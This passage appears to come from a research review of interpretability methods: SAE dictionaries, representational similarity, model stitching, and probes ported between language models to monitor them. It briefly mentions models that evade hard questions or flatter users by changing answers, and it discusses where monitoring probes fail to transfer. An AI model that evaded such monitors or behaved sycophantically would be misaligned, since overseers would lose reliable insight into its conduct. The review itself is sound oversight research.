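Decrypting the message brings the usable information back up to 1 bit. In ordinary information theory, processing a text can never increase the information it carries about something else, but it can increase the information that a limited observer can use. This is also why passing text through a reader model is useful. The reader's layers can turn a sarcastic sentence into activations from which a simple classifier can detect sarcasm, even though the same classifier might not detect it from the letters.

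The later steps of the reading procedure can lose more information. There are three sets of methods for predicting whether an answer shows a behavior: any function of the reader's activations, classifiers that use only the latents, and classifiers that use a single latent. Each set includes the next, so usable information can only fall or stay the same at each step, provided that all three sets include predicting the behavior's overall frequency. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes a related point about comparing models, which is that a representation may contain a lot of information in a form too complicated for a given predictor to use. Usable information also depends on direction, so model B may read A's concepts badly even if A reads B's well.

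Training may change what a target model's ordinary words mean, so a reader can fail to understand the model even when it encrypts nothing (see the section on language drift). Xu and colleagues show how to estimate usable information from samples, with error limits that shrink as the samples grow. But the analyst has to know which examples show the behavior, so the method can't reveal a behavior she hasn't thought of. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of how much structure a limited observer can extract from data, without reference to a particular task. The analyst doesn't have to name a behavior in advance, but the measure gives an amount of structure, not a list of what the reader missed.

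### Contradictions as a sign of a gap

A missing concept might still affect how the known ones relate to each other. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine a navigator who believes the Earth is flat and uses only the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But a diver who descends into the ocean gets closer to both, which makes no sense to the navigator without the concept of depth.

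Their test for such cases needs a model's activations, examples labeled for the known concepts, and a task such as detecting sarcasm. They train an SAE on the activations, a concept model that predicts the known concepts and uses only these for the task, and an ordinary classifier that goes straight from the activations to the task. Each known concept and each latent then has a direction. To compare directions $u$ and $v$, Parisini and colleagues compute

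$$s(u,v) = \frac{u^{\top}\bar F v}{\sqrt{(u^{\top}\bar F u)(v^{\top}\bar F v)}}, \qquad \bar F = \text{average of } p(1-p)\,g g^{\top}.$$

Here $p$ is the ordinary classifier's probability for an example, and $g$ is the direction in which its score rises fastest. The average covers examples on which the classifier is unsure, so the comparison emphasizes differences that matter for the task. Two known concepts $q_r$ and $q_l$ are frustrated by a latent $d_j$ if

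$$\operatorname{sign} s(q_r,q_l) \ne \operatorname{sign}\left[s(q_r,d_j)\,s(q_l,d_j)\right].$$

For example, positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, so their similarity is negative. Emotional intensity tends to occur with both, so the product on the right is positive. The score for a pair of concepts is the largest $|s(q_r,d_j)\,s(q_l,d_j)|$ among the latents that frustrate it, or zero if there are none.

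Parisini and colleagues tried this on 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. The score for positive and negative sentiment was higher when they left intensity out of the concept model. They found the same with photographs of gulls and terns when they left out the wing pattern. Ordinary similarity between directions, which ignores the task, showed no such difference.

This is modest evidence. The p-value was 0.0488 in both tests, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers chose concepts they already knew had the right pattern of signs. Calling the pattern a contradiction is also a little strong, because three quantities can be related this way without anything being wrong. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, some latent may well show this pattern for almost any pair of concepts, so a high score means little without a comparison like theirs, which kept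 the dictionary the same and changed only the set of known concepts.

A low score is even less informative, because a gap can leave no contradiction. The missing concept may be unrelated to the known ones, as depth would be on a flat Earth where going down doesn't change the distances to the poles. It may also be related to them in a way that is consistent with how they relate to each other, or the dictionary may lack a latent for it. The test also finds nothing if the ordinary classifier is linear, because $g$ is then the same for every example, so every similarity is 1 or −1 and the signs always agree.

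A formula from the same paper shows how an unrelated concept can go unnoticed. In a simplified model where all relations are linear and all quantities follow normal distributions, let $K$ be the strength of the signal that the known concepts carry about the task, including what they reveal indirectly about missing ones. Let $U$ be the strength of the missing signal that they don't reveal, and $\sigma^2$ the random noise. The best possible accuracy using the known concepts is

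$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{K}{U + \sigma^2}}.$$

The accuracy is 75% when $K = 1$, $U = 1$ and there is no noise, and also when $K = 1$, nothing is missing and $\sigma^2 = 1$. So an analyst who looks only at the known concepts can't tell a missing concept from noise. A classifier trained on the full activations could distinguish the two cases if the activations contain the missing concept, because its accuracy could approach 100% in the first and would stay at 75% in the second. But someone has to label examples of the task first. If the habit of switching to an easier question is unrelated to every concept in the reader's vocabulary, the description will be consistent without it, and the analyst will find no reason in the labels to collect those examples.

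## How similar the representations of different models are

Theory gives conditions under which two models must share a concept, but it can't establish how often real models meet them. Researchers have tried to find out by giving two models the same inputs and comparing their activations. If most models represent text in nearly the same way, an analyst has less reason to worry that the reader model lacks a distinction the target model makes.

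### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Much of this work responds to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argued that neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data or different kinds of input, such as images and text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and captions correspond to the shadows, and larger models supposedly represent more of the world behind them.

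Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different models to develop similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves a model fewer options. If there is a single best representation, larger models are more likely to get close to it. Finally, networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to get stronger as models get larger, which would stop large models from settling on different complicated solutions.

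For an idealized case, they also derive what the models would converge on. Suppose a model learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. In its best representation, the similarity of observations $a$ and $b$ is, up to a constant,

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)},$$

which is high if $a$ is much more common near $b$ than elsewhere. If images and captions both recorded the world without any loss, these quantities would be the same for both, and so would the similarities.

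Real captions leave a lot out, and no photograph can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. They also exempt systems built for one narrow purpose, which may use shortcuts that don't help with anything else. A similar exception might apply to the habits an analyst is looking for. If a company's final round of training teaches a model to dodge hard questions, the pressure to perform well on many tasks would not push other models to represent that habit in the same way.

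### Two measures of similarity

Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so the usual measures compare how each model arranges the same inputs. Neighbor overlap depends only on which inputs are closest together. For each of $n$ inputs, let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ inputs whose activations are most similar to those of input $i$ in model A, and $N_k^B(i)$ the same for model B. The score is the average share of neighbors that the two models have in common:

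$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)\right|.$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs, near or far. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables of the two models' activations, with one row per input, after subtracting each column's average. Linear CKA is

$$\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

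CKA and neighbor overlap can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose each model represents an answer by a single number, so CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of numbers. Four answers are about cooking, and two of these are evasive. Model A places the evasive answers at 0 and 1 and the direct ones at 3 and 4. Model B groups answers by length instead, and places the evasive ones at 0 and 3 and the direct ones at 1 and 4. Four answers about law follow the same pattern, 100 units higher. CKA is above 0.99 because both models separate cooking from law. But with $k=1$ the neighbor overlap is zero, because each answer's nearest neighbor matches it in evasiveness in A but in length in B.

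Nearest-neighbor overlap can also be high when CKA is low. Model A places two apologies at 0 and 1, two refusals at 10 and 11, and two jokes at 20 and 21, while model B swaps the positions of the refusals and the jokes. Every answer keeps its nearest neighbor, so the overlap is 1, but CKA is about 0.25.

Neither measure is very sensitive to rare behavior. If 20 of 1,000 answers show an unusual habit, the neighbor lists for those 20 can lower the overlap by at most 0.02, even if the models disagree about every neighbor on them.

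Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then compared the models mainly by neighbor overlap, with ten neighbors. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors overlapped with those of the vision models. But the overlap reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

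### What converges

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that unrelated representations score above zero. For two unrelated tables of random numbers with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for activations of length 1,024 and 0.8 for activations of length 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which reduces the effect, but wider models still get higher scores by chance. The chance level of neighbor overlap is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 here, regardless of width. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, which favors deep models because they have more layers to compare.

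Their correction is to shuffle the inputs of one model, so that images and captions no longer belong together, and repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. If $s$ is the real score and $c$ is a threshold that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They found no such agreement on the distances between neighbors. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the overall arrangement.

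Ten neighbors out of 1,024 is a coarse test, though. In such a small collection, the closest match to a photo of a car might be any other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) kept the 1,024 queries but searched for neighbors among as many as 15 million items. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When the collection contains many cars, the vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make. The overlap held steady only when $k$ grew to 1% of the collection, so the two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but organize the details differently. For recent language models, agreement with vision models also leveled off, even as their scores on reasoning tests improved.

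An analyst who uses one language model to read another's answers can be more optimistic, because both models work with text. In the larger collections, pairs of models with the same kind of input, such as the 3- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. Koepke and colleagues also gave six language models descriptions of photographs from the same category and compared how the models ranked the distances between the descriptions. The rank correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98, even across model families, which is the best evidence here that language models share fine distinctions. But the descriptions differ in what they depict, whereas the analyst needs a model that can distinguish a candid answer from an evasive one on the same subject.

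You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object to the Aristotelian reading because neighbor overlap differs from CKA both in being local and in ignoring distances. To separate these two differences, they link all the inputs in each model by the shortest possible network, called a minimum spanning tree, and count the links shared by the two trees. This measure covers the whole collection but still ignores distances. On the same 204 pairs, the number of shared links increased with capability much as neighbor overlap did.

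They then gave each shared neighbor or link a weight of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A-\log D_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are its rescaled lengths in the two models and a smaller $\tau$ is stricter. With $\tau = 0.1$, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to about 0.39. At that setting, neighbor overlap kept 39% of its value and tree overlap 35%, and at $\tau = 0.01$ both kept less than 6%. Any stricter test gives lower scores, but the increase with capability also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart they are.

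Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree because their tests differ in strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Equal distances guarantee equal neighbors, for example, but not the reverse. Some tests can't be ranked against each other, such as those comparing neighbor lists and the tree, because neither determines the other. The tests therefore form a partial ordering called a lattice. The Platonic hypothesis concerns the strongest test in the lattice, but the evidence for it comes from one of the weakest.

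They also dispute each of the later findings. An input's nearest neighbor is always linked to it in the tree, and about 88% of the shared links were of this kind, so tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as neighbor overlap with $k=1$. The disappearance of CKA's trend may come from calibrating the best score over all layers. For Meta's first LLaMA models, this calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85, but at a fixed middle or final layer the trend with model size kept its sign. The drop in larger collections occurs at least partly because the ten nearest neighbors out of 15 million lie much closer to the query than the ten nearest out of 1,024.

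Much of Koepke and colleagues' case holds despite the last objection, because pairs of models with the same kind of input underwent the same change and lost far less overlap. The objection about layers is more damaging, and it is still unclear whether models converge in the overall arrangement of their representations. None of the studies contradicts the claim that models share broad categories, so a reader would probably notice if a new model wrote more about law. The studies give much less reason to expect a reader to notice small differences between answers on the same topic.

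A high similarity score also wouldn't establish what the representations stand for. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. If an internal state responds to horses and to cows seen at a distance, it might stand for "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or stand for "horse or distant cow" and always be right. The paper argues that measures based on correlations can't be used to tell which. As with Quine's rabbit, the right label could remain uncertain even if two models arranged the same inputs in the same way.

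### Reading a question and preparing an answer

These comparisons all concern how models represent an input, but an analyst wants to describe behavior that the target generates. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) looked for a difference between the two. Usama and Chang gave 800 problems on math, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations to 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For their main results, they compared 14 of the models in pairs, using activations on the last token of each problem.

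They divided each model's layers at the first one where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would get the answer right. The average CKA was 0.875 in the layers before this point and 0.274 in the layers after it. Usama and Chang call this drop the generation gap. The name is a little misleading, because they measured the drop before the models had written anything. But a model computes the first word of its answer from the activations on this last token, so it probably prepares the answer in the later layers.

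Models' representations were also more similar on problems that most of the models got wrong. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least 10 solved. Neighbor overlap was also higher on the harder problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems a model's attention spreads more evenly over the text, so its activations resemble a general average that differs little between models. Their evidence is a correlation, and the pattern depends on the subject.

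| Type of problem | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Common misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Everyday situations | +0.007 |
| Math | −0.122 |

Only two of the four subjects clearly show models being most alike where they fail, and in math they are most alike where they succeed. Usama and Chang think math differs because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike.

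The size of these scores means little, because with about 200 problems per group, unrelated random activations of length 4,096 would have a CKA of about 0.95. Subtracting the averages, as Usama and Chang did, doesn't remove this effect. The comparison between hard and easy problems is more trustworthy, because the two groups are of similar size and neighbor overlap shows the same pattern. The generation gap is harder to judge, because the paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is difficult to reconcile with 0.274 unless the two figures cover very different layers.

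They also compared untrained models, whose weights are random. These had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models in the same test, and their neighbor overlap was also higher. Untrained models have learned no concepts, so much of the similarity must come from their shared architecture and the text itself. Shuffling the inputs, as Gröger and colleagues do, wouldn't correct for this, because two untrained models both represent texts with the same words as similar. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that a reader has learned the target's concepts, much as good labels for a random network's latents were weak evidence that the network had learned anything.

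If the generation gap is real, a reader model should be better at interpreting a target's text than at inferring the process that produced it, because the text is an input to the reader and models are most alike in how they process input. Suppose two models recognize a request for medical advice, and one refuses while the other answers with a warning. A reader can probably tell the refusal from the warning, regardless of how it would have responded itself. But its later layers compute its own next word, and they may have little in common with the layers that produced the target's refusal. A description based on the reader's latents is therefore more reliable as evidence that refusals became more common than as an explanation of why.

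### Two dictionaries for one model

A description uses latents rather than whole activations, and the dictionaries that define those latents introduce further differences. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed, which sets the random initial weights.

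To compare two dictionaries, they paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. They found that 42% of latents were shared between dictionaries of about 33,000 latents on the small model Pythia 160M, but only 30% between dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

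Latents without a match were harder to interpret on average, but many had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on the detection test described earlier. The latent it was paired with in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Although both dictionaries describe the same reader, if a new model cited such cases differently, the first dictionary might reveal the change and the second might not.

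The ReLU SAEs described at the beginning of this report gave more consistent results than TopK SAEs, a newer type that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token. Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, and adding latents reduced it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined how much the unmatched latents matter. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with about 16,000 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

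The unstable latents fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing them also damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions less than removing stable latents did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. Their labels were mostly about spelling and punctuation, and 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% of the labels for stable latents.

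This is somewhat reassuring, but both tests of damage average over ordinary text. A latent that fires only on a rare and dangerous behavior would also contribute little to those averages, so instability alone isn't a good reason to discard a latent.

The unstable latents were not simply noise either. One dictionary's unstable directions covered much the same part of the activation space as another's, even though the individual directions didn't match. A small example shows how this can happen. One dictionary might have the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another

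$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1),\quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2),\quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2).$$

Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none match at a cutoff of 0.7. Information that one latent carries in the first dictionary is spread over three latents in the second. A classifier that combines the three could recover it, but a procedure that counts latents one at a time might not.

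Gerasimov and colleagues don't show that every unstable latent arises in this way. But when they trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the labels could still score well, while the share of stable latents collapsed. Stability is therefore a useful check for failures that label scores can miss. However, greater stability came with a worse fit to the activations. ReLU dictionaries had almost no unstable latents but explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK dictionaries with about as many active latents.

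### Common concepts and rare ones

Paulo and Belrose conclude that dictionaries seem to diverge as they grow. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed set. They prove that if those features occur in enough combinations, any dictionary that describes the activations exactly with fewer directions in total must sometimes use at least twice as many at once.

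A real dictionary is usually too small to hold every feature. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and $T(m)$ the sum of these shares for all features beyond the $m$ most common. A well-trained dictionary of size $m$ then recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$, provided that the features don't always occur together and the number of active latents suits the data. The common features come first, and a larger dictionary adds rarer ones.

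They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In dictionaries of 4,096 latents, about 70% of the directions had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. The smaller dictionaries also mixed concepts that the largest one separated. For example, one latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which had separate latents in the largest dictionary.

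The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Peng and colleagues followed the latents of a small dictionary into larger ones. Those latents may persist even if the rarer ones that a large dictionary adds depend on the seed. Their condition also depends on how common a feature is in the dictionary's training text. When they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text, the dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. A habit common in a new model's answers but rare in the reader's training text could therefore have no latent, even if the reader represents it well.

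### How much mismatch can arise within one model

Researchers can also match the latents of two different models after training a separate dictionary for each. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work that did this for language models with different architectures. Directions in two models are not comparable, so Peng and colleagues looked for latents whose activations rise and fall together on the same texts. They compared an embedding model from Google's Gemini family with one based on Llama, using 131,072 latents for each. About 11,000 latents matched with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 with at least 0.5. The matches included latents for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in source code.

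At the stricter cutoff, about 92% of the latents had no match. Dictionaries for a single model also leave many latents unmatched, so this figure does not mean that the models' concepts differ by 92%.

| Dictionaries compared | Latents in each | Share matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, different seeds (Gerasimov and colleagues) | 16,384 | about 75% on average |
| Pythia 160M, different seeds (Paulo and Belrose) | 32,768 | 42% |
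| Llama 3 8B, different seeds (Paulo and Belrose) | about 131,000 | 30% |
| Embedding models, different training text (Peng and colleagues) | 16,384 | 26% to 59% |
| Two different embedding models (Peng and colleagues) | 131,072 | 8% or 21%, depending on the cutoff |

The rows use different matching rules, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But they suggest that changing only the seed can produce a mismatch of 25% to 70%.

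A rough calculation can separate the two sources. Let $w$ be the share of latents that match between two dictionaries for one model, $m$ the share that match between two models, and $c$ the share of concepts that the models have in common. If a common concept is as likely to produce matching latents in two models as in two dictionaries for one model, then

$$m = c\,w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{m}{w}.$$

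Suppose 24% of latents match between two models ($m$), and 30% match between two dictionaries for one of those models ($w$). Then $c = m/w$ is 80%, even though 76% of the latents have no match across the models. If $m$ equals $w$, the unmatched latents are not evidence that the models differ.

For the two embedding models, no value of $w$ is available for the same width and matching rule. Using the 30% from Llama 3 8B instead would give a $c$ of about 28% at the stricter cutoff and 69% at the looser one. This range is too wide to tell how many concepts the two models share, but it suggests that seed dependence doesn't explain the whole gap.

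An analyst can measure how much the choice of seed affects her descriptions by training a second dictionary for her reader model with a new seed, labeling it the same way and repeating the comparison. If the second description includes a real behavior that the first one missed, the reader model already represented that behavior, and the first dictionary or its labels failed to capture it.

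## Moving features, probes and explanations between models

A similarity score compares how two models arrange the same texts, but it doesn't establish that what researchers learn from one model will work on the other. A more direct test is to take a latent, a classifier or an explanation from one model and use it on the other. If a latent for apologies still fires on apologies in the second model, the two models represent apologies in compatible ways. If it doesn't, either the second model lacks the concept or the move went wrong, and it is often hard to tell which.

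### Stitching two models together

The usual way to move something between models is a learned map from one model's activations to the other's, called a stitch. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained two such maps for each of three pairs of models, one up from the smaller model A to the larger model B and one down from B to A:

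$$T_\uparrow(x^A) = P_\uparrow x^A + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(x^B) = P_\downarrow x^B + b_\downarrow.$$

Each map multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds an offset. Training brings the mapped activation for each token as close as possible to the other model's activation for the same token. It also penalizes any difference between an activation and the result of mapping it to the other model and back. The training text came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Both models in a pair belonged to the same family and split text into tokens the same way, which makes this an easy case.

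Chen and colleagues tested a stitch by running the early layers of one model, mapping the result, and running the remaining layers of the other model on it to predict the next token. The table gives the prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
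| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The GPT-2 pair did best. When GPT-2 small fed into GPT-2 medium, the stitched model performed almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small alone, so the larger model's later layers could use the activations but couldn't add what the smaller model's early layers had left out. Chen and colleagues describe the stitched losses as close to the originals, which overstates the match for Gemma. A loss of 3.28 instead of 2.36 means the stitched model typically gives the correct token only about 40% of the probability that the 9B model gives it.

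Loss rose less on round trips, which map activations into the other model's space and back. Sending the smaller model's activations through the larger model's space raised the smaller model's loss by less than 1% in all three pairs. The opposite trip raised the larger model's loss by 1.4% for GPT-2, 4.7% for Pythia and 13% for Gemma. This fits the idea that a larger model represents most of what a smaller one does, and more. But the smaller model's space also has fewer dimensions, so a trip through it would lose some information anyway.

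### Which latents survive the move

A stitch can also carry a whole dictionary. For an activation $x^B$ from the larger model, Chen and colleagues map it down, apply the smaller model's SAE, and map the reconstruction back up:

$$a = \sigma(W_{enc}\,T_\downarrow(x^B) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x}^B = T_\uparrow(W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}).$$

Multiplying out the matrices gives an ordinary SAE for model B, in which each latent's direction $d_i$ becomes $P_\uparrow d_i$. An analyst could in principle keep all the latents' old labels.

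The moved dictionaries fit badly. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.21 to 0.42 for Gemma, from 0.11 to 0.39 for GPT-2 and from 0.17 to 0.52 for Pythia. Part of this is due to the difference in activation length. Activations have length 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in the 9B model, so the moved directions can't cover the larger space, however much the two models have in common. The moved dictionary was more useful as a starting point for further training. On Pythia, it reached about 90% of variance explained with 30% to 50% less computation than a dictionary trained from scratch.

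To find out which latents survived, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their meaning. A sentence about buying apples, bananas and pears became one about fostering cats, dogs and fish. They classed a latent as structural if it fired on every version and as semantic otherwise. A latent for the last comma in a list, for example, would be structural. They then measured how closely each latent's contribution to next-token predictions matched in the two GPT-2 models.

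Structural latents mostly moved well between models. Many semantic latents were among the best matches, but many others were among the worst. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. That would be a problem for analysts, who care much more about specific meanings than about punctuation. The evidence is rough, though, because "semantic" here includes every latent that failed the test for structure, and the rewriting model made mistakes.

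Chen and colleagues ran a clearer test using languages. Steering a model means pushing its activations along a chosen direction while it generates text. They computed a direction for each of 20 European languages from translated sentences, then used it to steer the Gemma models on 163 prompts that didn't ask for any particular language. The table gives the share of answers in the intended language for four of the languages.

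| Language | 9B, own direction | 9B, direction from 2B | 2B, own direction | 2B, direction from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |

The Greek result is the most informative. Each model has its own direction that reliably produces Greek, so both have the concept, yet the 2B model's direction failed to transfer to the 9B model. A failed transfer is therefore poor evidence that the target model lacks a concept. For some other languages, the reported scores for the 9B model's own directions look wrong. Its own French direction reportedly worked 9% of the time, while the one transferred from the 2B model worked 69% of the time, so the averages over all languages deserve little weight.

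Transfer worked better for languages that are common in OpenWebText, the text that trained the stitch. A stitch can only learn to carry distinctions that appear often enough in its training text. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation for their weaker result when moving directions for following formatting instructions between the chat versions of the two models. Chat models receive special markers around each message, which web pages don't contain. An analyst comparing chat models would therefore do better to train the stitch on chats.

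The same problem appeared when they moved simple classifiers, each built on a few latents. For the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs, the classifiers worked reasonably well on most of eight datasets without retraining, but did poorly on the ones about code and languages. Retraining them on the same moved latents largely fixed this, so the latents still carried the information and only the classifiers' weights were wrong.

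### Predicting a larger model from a smaller one's latents

Researchers also use the word "transfer" for methods that involve no map between models. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report transfer from Gemma 2 2B to the instruction-tuned 9B model. They gave both models the same questions, recorded which of the 2B model's latents fired on each one, and trained a classifier on those latents to predict whether the 9B model would answer correctly. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and the 9B model's grades served as the classifier's labels. Only these labels passed between the models; the researchers didn't move any latents or weights.

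The 2B model's latents predicted the 9B model's correctness nearly as well as the 9B model's own latents, and sometimes better. The F1 score was above 0.8 with the right background passage and dropped by about 20% when Gallifant and colleagues removed the passage or replaced it with a different one.

This is encouraging for the reading procedure because it suggests that a small reader can detect what makes a question hard for a larger target. It is much weaker evidence of shared internals, because the classifier may have learned only which questions are obscure or whether the passage contains the answer, and both are facts about the text.

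### Probes and shared anchor texts

Probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Most compute a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ and compare it with a threshold, so each amounts to a direction in that model's activation space. Companies already use probes to detect misuse of deployed models, and each new model normally needs new probes. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes unchanged between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same number of dimensions, and found that the probes did no better than chance.

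Their solution is to describe every text by its angles to a fixed list of anchor texts. Let $g(x)$ be all of a model's activations for text $x$, joined across layers into one long vector, and let $a_1, \dots, a_k$ be the anchors. The new description is

$$r(x) = \left[\angle(g(x), g(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \angle(g(x), g(a_k))\right].$$

In every model, the seventeenth entry is the angle between that model's representations of the text and the seventeenth anchor. A probe trained on these entries in one model therefore also works on another. To use it there, the analyst runs the anchors through the new model once. She doesn't need labels from that model or a learned map between the two.

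Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, use a map instead, but a very restricted one. They pass 600 neutral sentences through both models and look for the rotation $R$ that best lines up the two sets of activations $u_i$ and $v_i$:

$$\min_R \sum_i \|R u_i - v_i\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^{\top}R = I.$$

The condition on the right means $R$ can turn the space but can't stretch or squeeze it. They use the nearest equivalent when the two spaces differ in size. They tested this on 30 ordered pairs drawn from six models in the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families.

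Both studies measure success by AUROC, which is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random example with the property than to a random one without it. Chance is 0.5, so the share of performance that survives a move is

$$\frac{A_{moved} - 0.5}{A_{own} - 0.5},$$

where $A_{own}$ is the score of a probe trained on the target itself.

| Property that the probe detects | Study | Share kept |
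|---|---|---|
| Which option the model is about to choose | Bakker and Louizos | 99% |
| Whether a prompt is unsafe, in two datasets | Alpman and Altun | 99% |
| How hard a math problem is | Alpman and Altun | 95% |
| Which option is correct | Bakker and Louizos | 91% |
| Whether a math solution will turn out correct | Bakker and Louizos | 88% |
| Whether a statement is true | Alpman and Altun | 86% |
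| Whether the model's answer is unsafe | Bakker and Louizos | 85% |
| Whether the model changes its answer to agree with the user | Alpman and Altun | about 75% |

Bakker and Louizos report figures for a source probe that they picked because it moved well among the other models. Alpman and Altun report figures for the kind of probe that moved best. With another common kind, the score on the last property fell from 0.82 to 0.62, so the probe kept only about 38% of its margin above 0.5.

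Alpman and Altun conclude that probes for properties of the prompt move well between models and probes for the model's own behavior don't. The first row of the table seems to be an exception, since a model's choice of option is behavior too. This is probably because being about to write "B" means much the same thing in every model. But whether "B" counts as giving in to the user depends on what that particular model would have answered if the user had kept quiet, which varies a lot between models. On one subset of the sycophancy prompts, 98% of the loss arose because the models reacted differently to the same user, and almost none because the direction failed to carry over. On all 300 prompts, that failure accounted for 69% of the loss. The test covered only 32 claims and four models, so these shares are uncertain.

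A hard math problem is hard for most models, so a probe that predicts whether one model will solve it may also work for another, even if the two models share no knowledge of how their solutions go wrong.

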